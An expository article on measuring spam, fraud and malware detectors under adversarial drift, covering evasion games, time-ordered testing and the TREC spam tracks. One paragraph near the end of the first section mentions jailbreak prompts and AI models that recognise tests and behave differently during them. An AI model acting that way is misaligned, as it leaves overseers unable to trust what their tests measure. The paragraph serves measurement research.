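# Measurement under adversarial concept drift in spam, fraud and malware detection

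## What the three detectors do and what drift means

Spam filters, card-fraud scorers and malware classifiers are detectors, programs that label an item, such as an email, a payment or a file, as malicious or legitimate. Most of them learn from past examples. Engineers fit a statistical model to old items whose true labels are known, then apply it to new ones. This works while new items resemble old ones, but in these fields they soon stop doing so, partly because spammers, card thieves and malware authors notice what gets blocked and change their methods. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between an item's features and its true label. It is usually called adversarial drift when opponents cause it by reacting to the detector. Adversarial drift harms measurement as well as detection, because a test on last year's items measures how well the detector performs against last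 year's opponents.

### What goes in, what comes out, and who supplies the answer

A spam filter takes in the headers and text of a message. One early method, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurred in past spam and in past legitimate mail. It treats each word of a new message as a separate piece of evidence and adds the evidence into a score. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) uses this method as its example. If the score passes a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder, or the mail server deletes it. The recipient supplies the correct label by marking a message as spam or rescuing one from the folder, but recipients may disagree. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004), defines spam strictly as unsolicited commercial email from a stranger, but observes that people also use the word for anything they did not want. Filtering companies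 get cleaner labels from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam, though these supply no examples of legitimate mail.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control on card payments. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit, and fixed rules refuse payments that look clearly wrong, all within milliseconds. After a payment goes through, hand-written scoring rules and a trained model examine it more closely. The model takes a feature vector, a list of numbers that describe the payment (such as its amount and terminal) and compare it with the cardholder's history (such as average spending, earlier payments that day and the place of the last purchase). From these numbers it estimates the probability of fraud. Finally, human investigators call the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments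 and record each of those payments as genuine or fraudulent. Scoring takes less than a second, but confirming a fraud can take days or weeks, according to the Handbook's *Introduction*.

Few investigators are available to check fraud alerts. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, worked with data from the payment company Worldline and fixed the output at 100 alerts a day because of cost and staffing. Fraud that raises no alert is discovered later, if at all, often through a chargeback, the reversal of a payment that the cardholder has disputed. Some payments are neither approved nor blocked on the score alone. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes two thresholds: payments that score below the lower one go through, those above the upper one are blocked, and an analyst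 reviews the rest.

A malware classifier gives each file a score. In *EMBER2024*, a public collection of more than 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) turn each Windows program into 2,568 numbers without running it, and a trained model computes the score from these numbers. They record such things as the sizes of the file's sections, the text strings inside it, its digital signature and any errors in parsing it. Analysts can't examine three million files by hand, so the labels come from VirusTotal, an online service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues count a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as benign if none does on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discard everything in between, which removes many of the doubtful cases that a detector in real use would have to judge.

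The threshold of five is a convention. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal. Fifty of them counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, fifteen required five or more engines, and ten relied on a hand-picked set of engines that differed from paper to paper. All but eleven papers collected the verdicts only once, although engines revise them. When Zhu and colleagues scanned 14,423 files daily for more than a year, they found that a voting threshold made the labels more stable, but also that some groups of engines give correlated verdicts, so their votes are not independent. The antivirus engines are themselves detectors, so a malware classifier's high score shows that it agrees with other detectors after they have had a month to update their verdicts. The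 month matters because EMBER2024 includes 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that enough engines flagged later.

### Counting errors

Every measure of a detector starts from the confusion table, which counts its decisions against the true labels. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments in a day and 0.2% of them are fraudulent, the proportion in Carcillo and colleagues' data. The detector raises 100 alerts, 40 of them correct.

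| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 60 false positives | 100 |
| Not flagged | 160 false negatives | 99,740 true negatives | 99,900 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of items in real use that are malicious, here 200 in 100,000. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flagged, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flagged, here 60 of 99,800, or about 0.06%. With only 100 alerts for 200 frauds, even a perfect model could not have exceeded 50% recall, which is one reason fraud teams prefer to measure precision among the top alerts.

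F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.27 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that flagged every payment would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 0.2% and an F1 of about 0.004, whereas the ordinary average would be about 50%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading for this bank. The detector in the table is right 99.78% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time. Precision and F1 also have a weakness, which Prati and de Faria (2026) describe in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. They change when the base rate changes, even if the detector handles each class exactly as before, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

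### Three ways the data can change

Each item has features *x* and a label *y*. The items that reach a detector at time *t* follow a joint distribution P_t(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability that an item has those features and that label. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as this joint distribution, and drift between times *t* and *u* as any difference between P_t(*x*, *y*) and P_u(*x*, *y*).

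Under that wide definition, every change in the data is concept drift. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) adopts it because so many papers already had. Other papers distinguish between types of change and reserve the term for some of them. The names for these types also vary in meaning between papers. Webb and colleagues complain of inconsistent terminology, yet they list "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the features. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), the same phrase means a change in the class proportions alone.

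For measurement the finer division is the useful one, because the changes do different damage. Bayes' rule, written as odds, shows how:

P(spam | *x*) / P(legitimate | *x*) = [P(*x* | spam) / P(*x* | legitimate)] × [P(spam) / P(legitimate)]

The left side is the odds that a message with features *x* is spam. The bracket containing *x* shows how much more common those features are in spam than in legitimate mail, and the other bracket is the base rate as odds.

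Prior shift changes the base rate, the share of mail that is spam, but not what spam or legitimate mail looks like. In 2002 a large number of unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, chiefly in Korea and China, and spam surged around the world. Fawcett estimated that the spam share of a mailbox varied between 67% and 99% from week to week that year. The estimate is rough because he paired one man's spam archive with his own saved mail, but one person's actual mail over a month also varied widely, from 32% to 90% spam. If a word is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail and half of all mail is spam, a message judged on that word alone has an 80% probability of being spam. If 90% of mail is spam, the probability rises to 97%. The change in base rate multiplies every message's odds of being spam by the same factor, so a filter that ranked messages correctly still does, and correcting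 its base rate is enough to fix its probabilities.

The features can also change while P(*y* | *x*) stays fixed, which statisticians call covariate shift. In December more messages mention Christmas, both greetings and advertisements. If the share of spam is the same as in June, both among messages that mention Christmas and among those that don't, then only the mix of mail has changed. A filter whose probabilities were correct in June will still have correct probabilities in December. Its total number of errors may still rise if the messages that have become more common are ones it was always more likely to misclassify.

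Concept drift in the narrow sense changes the bracket containing *x*, and by different factors for different messages. The words "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam until a wave of letters offered a share of a Nigerian bank account. They then became strong evidence, while the words in mortgage advertisements were as strong evidence as before. No single correction repairs a filter after such a change, so it needs fresh labelled messages. Until they arrive, its old test score reflects a relation between words and spam that no longer holds.

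It is harder to measure how much a concept has drifted than to detect that it has. Fawcett knew of no agreed measure, but Webb and colleagues later proposed several based on the distance between two distributions. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between its start and its end, and its path length is the sum of the small movements in between. If a vocabulary appears each December and vanishes in January, the drift from one June to the next has a magnitude near zero but a considerable path length. A tester who compared only the two Junes would miss it.

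### Why live spam filtering is harder than sorting a fixed pile of messages

Researchers in the early 2000s mostly treated spam filtering as a static text-classification task. They trained a filter on one part of a fixed collection of messages and counted its errors on the rest. Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, listed five properties of filtering on a live mailbox that this method leaves out.

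- The classes are uneven in size and their proportions drift. Research collections at the time contained anything from 16.6% to 88.2% spam.
- Errors have unequal and uncertain costs. A missed spam message irritates, while a lost legitimate one may do real harm, and only the user knows how much. Researchers had set the ratio of the two costs by guesswork, at 1, 10 or 100.
- The text needs elaborate parsing, because senders distort words with stray punctuation and hidden formatting that a human reader never sees.
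- "Spam" is a bundle of unrelated topics on different timetables. In a 2002 archive Fawcett found words that recurred all year ("free", "click"), others that came in a single burst ("lagos", in week 18), and "christmas", which presumably returns every year.
- The senders are intelligent and adapt to the filter.

To show that the changing share of spam matters, Fawcett combined base rate and error cost into one quantity that runs from 0 to 1. He assumed that losing a legitimate message costs ten times as much as letting spam through. Over the month in which the spam share went from 32% to 90%, the quantity moved from 0.04 to 0.47. That range covers nearly half the scale, and any detector that performs best somewhere within it could be the right one for that mailbox at some point in the month. The result depends on one person's mail and an assumed cost ratio, but it makes a ranking of filters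 at a single fixed spam share look fragile.

### Drift that depends on the detector

The last property on Fawcett's list differs from the others because the change is a response to the filter. Spam topics change with or without filters. In April 2003, for example, a craze for playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials filled mailboxes with advertisements, and it would have done so even if nobody had run a filter. Spammers started breaking up words, however, because filters looked for whole ones. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) identify three features of adversarial drift: only the malicious items change; the change depends on the deployed detector, which the opponent has first probed; and the change is meant to defeat that detector, so it counts only if the detector's performance falls.

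For measurement, adversarial drift differs from ordinary drift because the distribution P_t(*x*, *y*) depends on the detector *C* in use as well as on time, so a different *C* would have produced different data. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues criticized existing drift-handling methods for letting the data source change over time but not as a function of the classifier. They instead modeled detection as a game between classifier and adversary.

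Suppose a company has run filter A for a year and wants to know whether filter B is better, so it scores both on last month's mail. Spammers have had a year to learn how to evade A but no chance to adapt to B, so the comparison favors B even if every label is correct and every message is recent. Running B alone for a while would give a fairer figure, because spammers would have begun adapting to it.

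Alignment measurement tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, including when it has reason or opportunity not to. Part of it is detection in the sense used so far. A company that offers a language model can run a program beside it to flag jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model give help that it was trained to refuse. People who write jailbreaks can revise them as spammers revise mail. The comparison is looser when the model itself is under test, with the test in place of the filter and the model's behaviour in place of the mail. A model that can recognise a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, may behave differently during it, so the behaviour measured depends on the test. Researchers on spam, fraud and malware have dealt with that kind of dependence for more than twenty years. They had no doubt about the opponent's motive, and for many items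 a recipient, a cardholder or an analyst eventually found out whether the item was spam, fraud or malware. Alignment researchers may lack these advantages.

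## How attackers move in response to a detector

An attacker who alters an item to get it past a detector usually loses something by doing so. A spammer who takes the product's name out of an advertisement may reach more inboxes but sell less. Dalvi and colleagues based their game-theoretic model on such losses, which largely determine how far a detector's performance falls once attackers start reacting to it.

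### The costs on each side

The game is between an attacker and a defender who runs the detector. The defender gains or loses points for each decision and may also lose points for measuring a feature, though that penalty is almost zero in spam filtering. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues gave the defender 1 point for each correct decision. They deducted 1 point for each spam message let through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message blocked.

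The attacker gains a fixed amount for each malicious item that gets through (20 points in the experiments) and loses W_i(x_i, x_i′) for changing feature *i* from x_i to x_i′. There is no loss for leaving a feature unchanged, and the total loss for altering an item is the sum over its features. The attacker can alter only malicious items.

The defender moves first and trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, as if nobody would react. Write U(*a*, *b*) for the defender's payoff from deciding *a* when the truth is *b*, with + for malicious and − for legitimate. The filter does best by flagging an item when its odds of being malicious exceed

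[U(−, −) − U(+, −)] / [U(+, +) − U(−, +)]

With the payoffs above and the lowest penalty, this threshold is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5.

The attacker knows how the filter works. For each malicious item that the filter would flag, the attacker finds the easiest changes that would bring the filter's estimated odds that the item is malicious down to the threshold. If the gain from getting through outweighs the effort of making those changes, the attacker sends the altered item, and otherwise the original.

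The defender then works out what the attacker will do and corrects the filter. Legitimate items look the same as before and the base rate has not moved, so only one probability needs correcting:

P_A(*x*′ | malicious) = Σ P(*x* | malicious), summed over every *x* that the attacker would turn into *x*′ or leave as *x*′

The corrected filter uses P_A in Bayes' rule. The defender computes P_A from old data and the assumed costs, so the filter needs no newly labelled messages.

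This depends on the strong assumptions that each player knows the other's costs, the attacker believes the defender is unaware of the game, and nobody has tampered with the training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) drops the last assumption. It describes attackers who plant messages for a filter to learn from, sometimes to make it block legitimate mail until its users abandon it. Recall alone would not reveal that kind of attack.

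### An example with two features

Suppose half of all items are malicious and the detector measures two yes-or-no features. Feature A occurs in 90% of malicious items and 10% of legitimate ones, and feature B occurs in 20% of malicious items and 60% of legitimate ones. If the features are independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes, the items divide as follows.

| A | B | Share of malicious items | Share of legitimate items | Odds of being malicious |
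|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | 72% | 4% | 18 |
| present | present | 18% | 6% | 3 |
| absent | absent | 8% | 36% | 0.22 |
| absent | present | 2% | 54% | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 5.5, the filter flags only items that have A and lack B. It catches 72% of malicious items and wrongly flags 4% of legitimate ones. Its average payoff is 0.50 points per item, where 1 would be perfect.

Now suppose the attacker gains 10 points for each malicious item that gets through, but loses 2 for adding or removing B and 12 for removing A. Removing A loses more than the attacker can gain, while adding B leaves a net gain of 8, so the attacker adds B to every malicious item in the top row, which moves it to the row below. The filter then catches nothing, and its average payoff falls to −0.22.

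The defender recalculates. Items with both features now make up 90% of malicious items and still 6% of legitimate ones, which gives odds of 15, and attackers no longer send items with A alone. The corrected filter flags only items with both features. It catches 90% of malicious items, wrongly flags 6% of legitimate ones and scores 0.57, more than the original filter scored before anyone reacted.

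That score lasts until the attackers respond by no longer adding B and by removing it from items that had it from the start. The corrected filter then catches nothing again, and its payoff drops to −0.33. If the defender recalculates once more, the result is the original filter, and the cycle repeats.

A cruder filter that flags every item with A, regardless of B, would catch 90% of malicious items and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones, for a payoff of 0.35. Attackers don't try to evade it, because they would lose 12 points by doing so and gain only 10. A test on unaltered data therefore ranks the original filter higher (0.50 to 0.35), but the crude filter does better in use (0.35 to −0.22).

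### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested filters on real messages against a simulated spammer. One of their two collections held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. At the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. This was slightly better than the ordinary filter's result on unaltered spam, because when a spammer alters nearly every message, an unaltered message that looks like spam is probably legitimate.

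The anticipating filter's advantage shrank when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. It missed 164 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408. Both tests favoured the anticipating filter because the simulated spammer followed exactly the rules that filter assumed. A real spammer may find some changes easier or harder than the filter assumes, or make changes it doesn't consider.

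The game between spammer and filter never settled over repeated rounds. The spammer padded messages with words typical of legitimate mail, and after retraining, the filter treated those words as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and after the next retraining they counted as signs of legitimate mail again. The filter's payoff alternated between two values, so the result of a single-round test would have depended on when it was run.

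### What an attacker must spend to learn about a filter

Real spammers don't know a filter's internal weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined a filter's minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any item it lets through. They then counted how many trial items an attacker must submit to find one that gets through at close to that cost.

Their main result for spam concerns linear filters, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, when every change counts equally. An attacker can always evade such a filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of trials needed to find them grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds even though identifying which features matter can be computationally intractable, so an attacker can defeat a filter without understanding most of it.

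Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters, a maximum-entropy model and a naive Bayes model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate test mail. A simulated attacker had to change a median of 10 to 12 words to get a message past the maximum-entropy filter and 23 to 34 to get one past the naive Bayes filter, depending on the vocabulary available. The median number of trials ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, though Lowd and Meek expected an attacker who knew the field to need far fewer. At the outset, 16% of attempts against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the maximum-entropy filter failed.

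Two filters with the same false positive rate thus differed by a factor of two or more in the effort needed to evade them. The confusion table does not show that difference, which tests with adaptive attacks try to reveal. The filters were also not retrained during the experiment, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of a filter would help an attacker evade it after retraining.

### Stable points

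Two later theories extend the same dependence beyond spam. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced the first, strategic classification, in a 2016 paper of that name. It models people who change their own features, at a cost, to get a decision they want, as a loan applicant might. The designer publishes a rule and tries to choose the one that will perform best after people respond to it. In the two-feature example, that rule is the crude filter.

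*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, covers any predictor whose use changes the data, whether or not anyone is hostile. A traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads is a case. Let θ stand for the predictor's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows once it is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for its loss on an item *z*. Its average loss in use is

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(*z*; θ)]

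The settings appear twice, because they determine both the decisions and the data. A setting θ_S is a stable point if

θ_S = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_S)} [ℓ(*z*; θ)]

A predictor is stable if retraining it on the data produced by its use returns the same predictor. The optimal predictor is instead the one that minimizes PR(θ). Repeated retraining converges to a stable predictor if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the predictor shifts the data by a sufficiently small amount.

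The two-feature example has no stable point, because whichever filter the defender runs, retraining on the resulting data yields a different one. Retraining discards even the crude filter, which performs best in use. While the crude filter runs, attackers have no reason to alter anything, and the original filter scores higher on unaltered data.

At equilibrium, a detector's measured performance on current data will hold as long as both sides' incentives stay the same, but that performance may be poor. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton computed approximate equilibria for simulated items with six features, in a version of the game where the attacker moves first. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, an attacker who altered nothing gained 0.19 out of a possible 1. Altering items without penalty raised the gain to 0.50, but a modest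 penalty for each unit of change brought it back to 0.20. When alteration carried no penalty and false positives were weighted ten times as heavily as misses, the gain reached 0.98, and the defender's best policy was to let nearly everything through.

Kantarcioglu and colleagues conclude that defenders should choose features that are hard for attackers to change. They cite a case from 2005, when the share of spam fell after providers began checking the network addresses that mail came from and stopped home computers from sending mail directly. The paper's simulations searched only a limited set of possible alterations, so the exact gains mean little.

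### Three changes that look alike

All of this theory assumes that attackers react. Showing that they do is harder, because last year's test results can become wrong for three reasons. Attackers may react to the detector. They may also follow a fashion, such as the playing-card craze of 2003, or take up a cheaper tool. Or legitimate traffic may change, which weakens a feature as evidence even if attackers do nothing, as when honest senders start using a word that used to mark spam. A drift alarm can go off in all three cases.

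Attackers may change their methods in reaction to a detector or because of fashion. Neither changes legitimate items, so the two have to be told apart by timing, which is weak evidence when many things happen in the same year. Comparing attackers who faced different detectors over the same period would be a stronger design, but none of the studies below does this.

### Old filters on new spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues used old filters to measure how spam evolved. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages that spam traps had collected between 1998 and 2010. SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that scores each message against hundreds of hand-written rules, each looking for one spamming technique. The researchers switched off rules that needed outside information, such as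 blacklists, because past versions of that information were not always available.

For each release, they counted how often its new rules matched each year's spam. Matches peaked around the release date and then declined for every release but the last, which was too recent to judge. The January 2007 release was the best of the six on more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Spammers still used some old techniques, however. In 2010 the newest release was the best detector for only about 60% of spam, and some of the rest matched rules that were several years old.

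After a rule appeared against a technique, spammers used some techniques less and others more. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and invalid dates from 23% to 4%. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% and declined only after 2008. Five of the ten persistent techniques that the researchers list involve the greeting a sending computer uses to identify itself. These may have survived because a spammer who sends through other people's hijacked computers can't easily change how those computers connect.

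The researchers attribute the declines to spammers' reactions, but ordinary changes in popularity would produce much the same pattern. Developers write rules against techniques that are common at the time, and a technique chosen at its peak will tend to decline whether or not anyone detects it. The techniques on the extinct list started at 11% to 28% of spam, while those on the persistent list started at 1% to 3%. Part of that gap exists because a technique found in 2% of spam cannot fall by ten percentage points.

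Spammers used to break up words with hidden formatting code. An earlier study by Pu and Webb dated the decline of this trick from the end of 2003, half a year before SpamAssassin released rules against it in June 2004. Guerra and colleagues still treat the timing as a match that supports the view that filters drove the trick out. Other filters may have caught it sooner, but Guerra and colleagues' study covers only SpamAssassin. It also contains no legitimate mail, so it can't show how ordinary correspondence changed.

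Guerra and colleagues also cite a dissenting result from 2004, in which Sullivan reduced the rule matches of 2,500 spam messages to two dimensions. The dimension that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information, and the one that changed captured 16%. He concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth. The sample was small, but the result fits the finding that old techniques stay in use.

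### Payment fraud moves to the customer

Payment fraudsters often have to get past an authentication rule before they face the fraud detector. A chip makes a card hard to copy for use at a terminal, but it does not protect payments made by typing the card number into a website. Since 2020, European law has required strong customer authentication for online payments, which means payers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone.

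Payment fraud in the European Economic Area grew from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while its share of the value of all payments stayed at about 0.002%, according to joint figures from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). Some of the growth in euros therefore reflects growth in legitimate payments, though such coarse rounding could hide a real rise in the share. The EBA judged that strong authentication still worked against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, and that manipulation of payers was increasing.

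In payer manipulation, the criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that fraudsters themselves issued most fraudulent card payments, typically with stolen details, but that payer manipulation was the dominant type of credit-transfer fraud in nearly all countries. Credit-transfer fraud was rarer than card fraud, but each case cost more in most countries. A shift to payer manipulation is hard for a detector to follow because the genuine customer makes the payment and passes every identity check.

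Secondary accounts differ on the amount of credit-transfer fraud. Mondaq's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts it at €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24%, and card fraud at €1.3 billion, up 4%. A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) gives €2.2 billion for credit transfers. By either figure, credit-transfer fraud is now larger than card fraud.

The pattern is consistent with authentication having pushed criminals towards customers, but the figures can't establish it. They begin in 2022, after both chips and strong authentication had arrived, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. Annual totals do not show whether the same criminals switched methods, and scams might have grown anyway as more people moved money online. Mondaq notes that fraudsters may be exploiting payments exempt from strong authentication. Comparing exempt with authenticated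 payments in the same year would avoid the timing problem, but banks exempt payments partly because they look safe, so the two groups already differ in risk.

### Machine-written spam and phishing

Language models have made it easier for attackers to reword their messages. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with the email-security company Barracuda to measure how much attackers use these models. Because nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a given email, the researchers assumed that people wrote every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If their software classed one of these emails as machine-written, they counted it as a false positive.

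Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which uses data from February 2022 to April 2025, reports that by the end of that period language models wrote 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster asks a senior employee for a payment. Machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

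The timing suggests that a new tool was the main cause, so the change looks more like fashion than a reaction to detectors. There was some reaction too, since attackers also appeared to be testing reworded versions of the same message to see which got past defences. The sample cannot show how much, because it contains only emails that Barracuda detected and so misses any rewording that evaded detection completely. Honest senders use the same tools, so researchers would also need the share of machine-written text in legitimate mail to tell whether polished prose has become any more typical of spam than of ordinary business letters.

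*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which emails that a language model had tailored to each recipient using web searches drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details, which the model made easy to add. In the terms of Dalvi's game, the attacker's payoff rises while the cost of changing the message falls. The experiment does not show how many criminals have begun to personalise their messages.

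## Testing detectors in the order events happened

Most tests of a trained classifier begin by shuffling the data. In *k*-fold cross-validation, researchers divide a collection at random into *k* equal parts, often ten. They train the classifier on all but one part, count its errors on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. The average is a good estimate of future performance as long as future items resemble past ones. When spam or malware changes over time, however, shuffling gives the classifier an advantage that no detector has in use, because it can learn from spam sent in April and May before being tested on spam from March. A time-ordered test removes this advantage by training only on items older than every test item.

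Malware adds to the problem because it comes in families, groups of closely related programs. In *TESSERACT*, a study of Android malware, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) point out that cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training data. In ten-fold cross-validation, if a malicious file has only one relative in the collection, that relative is in the training data 90% of the time. If it has two, at least one is there 99% of the time. A shuffled test therefore mostly measures how well the detector spots other variants of familiar families. This is much easier than spotting families that did not exist when the detector was trained, which it has to do in real use.

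### The TREC spam track

Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *Online supervised spam filter evaluation*, ran eleven variants of six open-source spam filters on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. Each filter got the messages in sequence and received feedback as it went along. Cormack used the same kind of design for the spam track that ran from 2005 to 2007 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on shared data.

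The organisers wrote a free toolkit that gave a filter one message at a time in chronological order. For each message, the filter returned a verdict and a score for how likely the message was to be spam. In the basic version of the test, the toolkit then gave the filter the correct label, as if an ideal user had read the message at once and reported any error. Because the filter classified each message before learning its label, every message could be used first for testing and then for training.

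Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, explains that capturing everything a person receives is simple, but getting all that person's correspondents to agree to its publication is nearly impossible. The track therefore used both private and public collections of mail, or corpora. Each private corpus came from one person's real mail, and participants gave their filters to the owner to run. Anyone who accepted the usage terms could get the public corpora, but these were partly artificial. For 2005 the organisers combined emails that had become public during a federal investigation of the energy company Enron with recent spam from an archive. They altered the spam so that it seemed to have reached the same people in the same period. The corpus has 92,189 messages, according to the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*.

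The organisers of the TREC 2006 Spam Track created an artificial order for the spam in their English public corpus. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes how they combined legitimate messages from the web with spam collected in a single month, May 2006. They paired each spam message with a legitimate one and changed the spam's headers to match the legitimate message's recipient, mail server and approximate date. They then found and removed a handful of traces of the alteration, such as wrong daylight saving times, which a filter might have learned to recognise instead of spam. The corpus can be used to compare how quickly filters learn, but not how well they keep up with spam that changes over months.

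The 2007 public corpus does not have this defect because it contains all 75,419 messages delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007 (Cormack and Lynam, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*). The table lists the corpora whose make-up the organisers or participants published in detail.

| Year | Corpus | Legitimate | Spam | Share of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Public, English | 39,399 | 52,790 | 57% |
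| 2006 | Public, English | 12,910 | 24,912 | 66% |
| 2006 | Public, Chinese | 21,766 | 42,854 | 66% |
| 2006 | Private, "MrX2" | 9,039 | 40,135 | 82% |
| 2006 | Private, "SB2" | 9,274 | 2,695 | 23% |
| 2007 | Public, English | 25,220 | 50,199 | 67% |
| 2007 | Private, "MrX3" | 8,082 | 153,893 | 95% |

The share of spam ranged from 23% to 95% across the corpora, so precision and F1 would not have been comparable between them. Cormack instead reported the percentages of legitimate mail and of spam that each filter misclassified. He also reported the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen spam message lower than a randomly chosen legitimate one. This ranking error does not depend on the threshold or the share of spam. A ranking error of 0.05% means that the filter misorders one in 2,000 pairs of one spam and one legitimate message.

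In 2005, 17 organisations entered 53 filters, which the track tested on 318,482 messages in four corpora. The best filter on the public corpus was a data-compression model from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. At a threshold that blocked 0.1% of legitimate mail, it missed about 1.8% of spam. Cormack found that the common open-source filters performed well, though their results had been better in some other published tests and worse in others.

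### Four kinds of feedback

Real users read their mail in batches, forget to report errors, and may never report any. In 2006 the organisers added a delayed mode, which gave the filter the correct answer only after a random delay averaging between 500 and 1,000 messages, to represent several days of mail. The ranking error of OSBF-Lua, arguably the best filter that year, rose from 0.054% to 0.167% on the English public corpus and from 0.130% to 0.369% on the harder private one. Nearly all filters did worse with the delay, and Cormack saw little sign that they had learned from messages still waiting for a label.

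The 2007 track had four modes: immediate, delayed, partial and active (Cormack, 2007, *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*). Twelve groups took part. Sculley and Wachman of Tufts University published their results in all four modes. The table compares the ranking errors of one of their filters on the public corpus with those of SpamProbe, an open-source filter.

| Mode | Labels available to the filter | Tufts filter | SpamProbe |
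|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Every message, right after the verdict | 0.010% | 0.062% |
| Delayed | The first 10,000 messages only | 0.023% | 0.137% |
| Partial | 30,388 messages to one recipient | 0.086% | 0.487% |
| Active | Up to 1,000 messages that the filter selects | 0.014% | not tested |

Partial feedback was the hardest mode, although it provided three times as many labels as delayed feedback. Sculley and Wachman, in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, traced the errors to other recipients' mail. The ranking error was 0.019% on the mail of the person who supplied the labels and 1.75% on everyone else's. Testing on that person's mail alone would have missed nearly all of the errors.

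In 2006, "delayed" meant that labels arrived late. In the later test, they stopped altogether after 10,000 messages, and the filter had to classify another 65,000 without learning. Sculley and Wachman took the higher error as evidence of concept drift, but it is weak evidence because the filter also had far fewer examples to learn from. Their own figures fit that simpler explanation, since error was 0.11% with labels for only the first 1,000 messages and 0.023% with labels for the first 10,000. More old labels might have closed the gap without any recent ones.

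The active mode made the best use of labels. The Tufts filter in the table requested labels for messages it could not classify confidently, and with 1,000 labels it came close to its result with all 75,419. With labels for 1,000 messages chosen at random, its error was 2.95%. Two other Tufts filters did worse than this one in active mode because they did not use their full quota of requests.

By 2007 the basic test had become too easy. With immediate feedback, one Jožef Stefan Institute filter misclassified 0.44% of legitimate mail and 0.20% of spam, according to figures from NIST, the US standards agency that hosts TREC. Sculley and Wachman doubted that human judges agreed often enough for anyone to measure further progress. They found that a single German message in capital letters, apparently a stock tip that the organisers had labelled legitimate, caused a visible jump in all their error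 curves.

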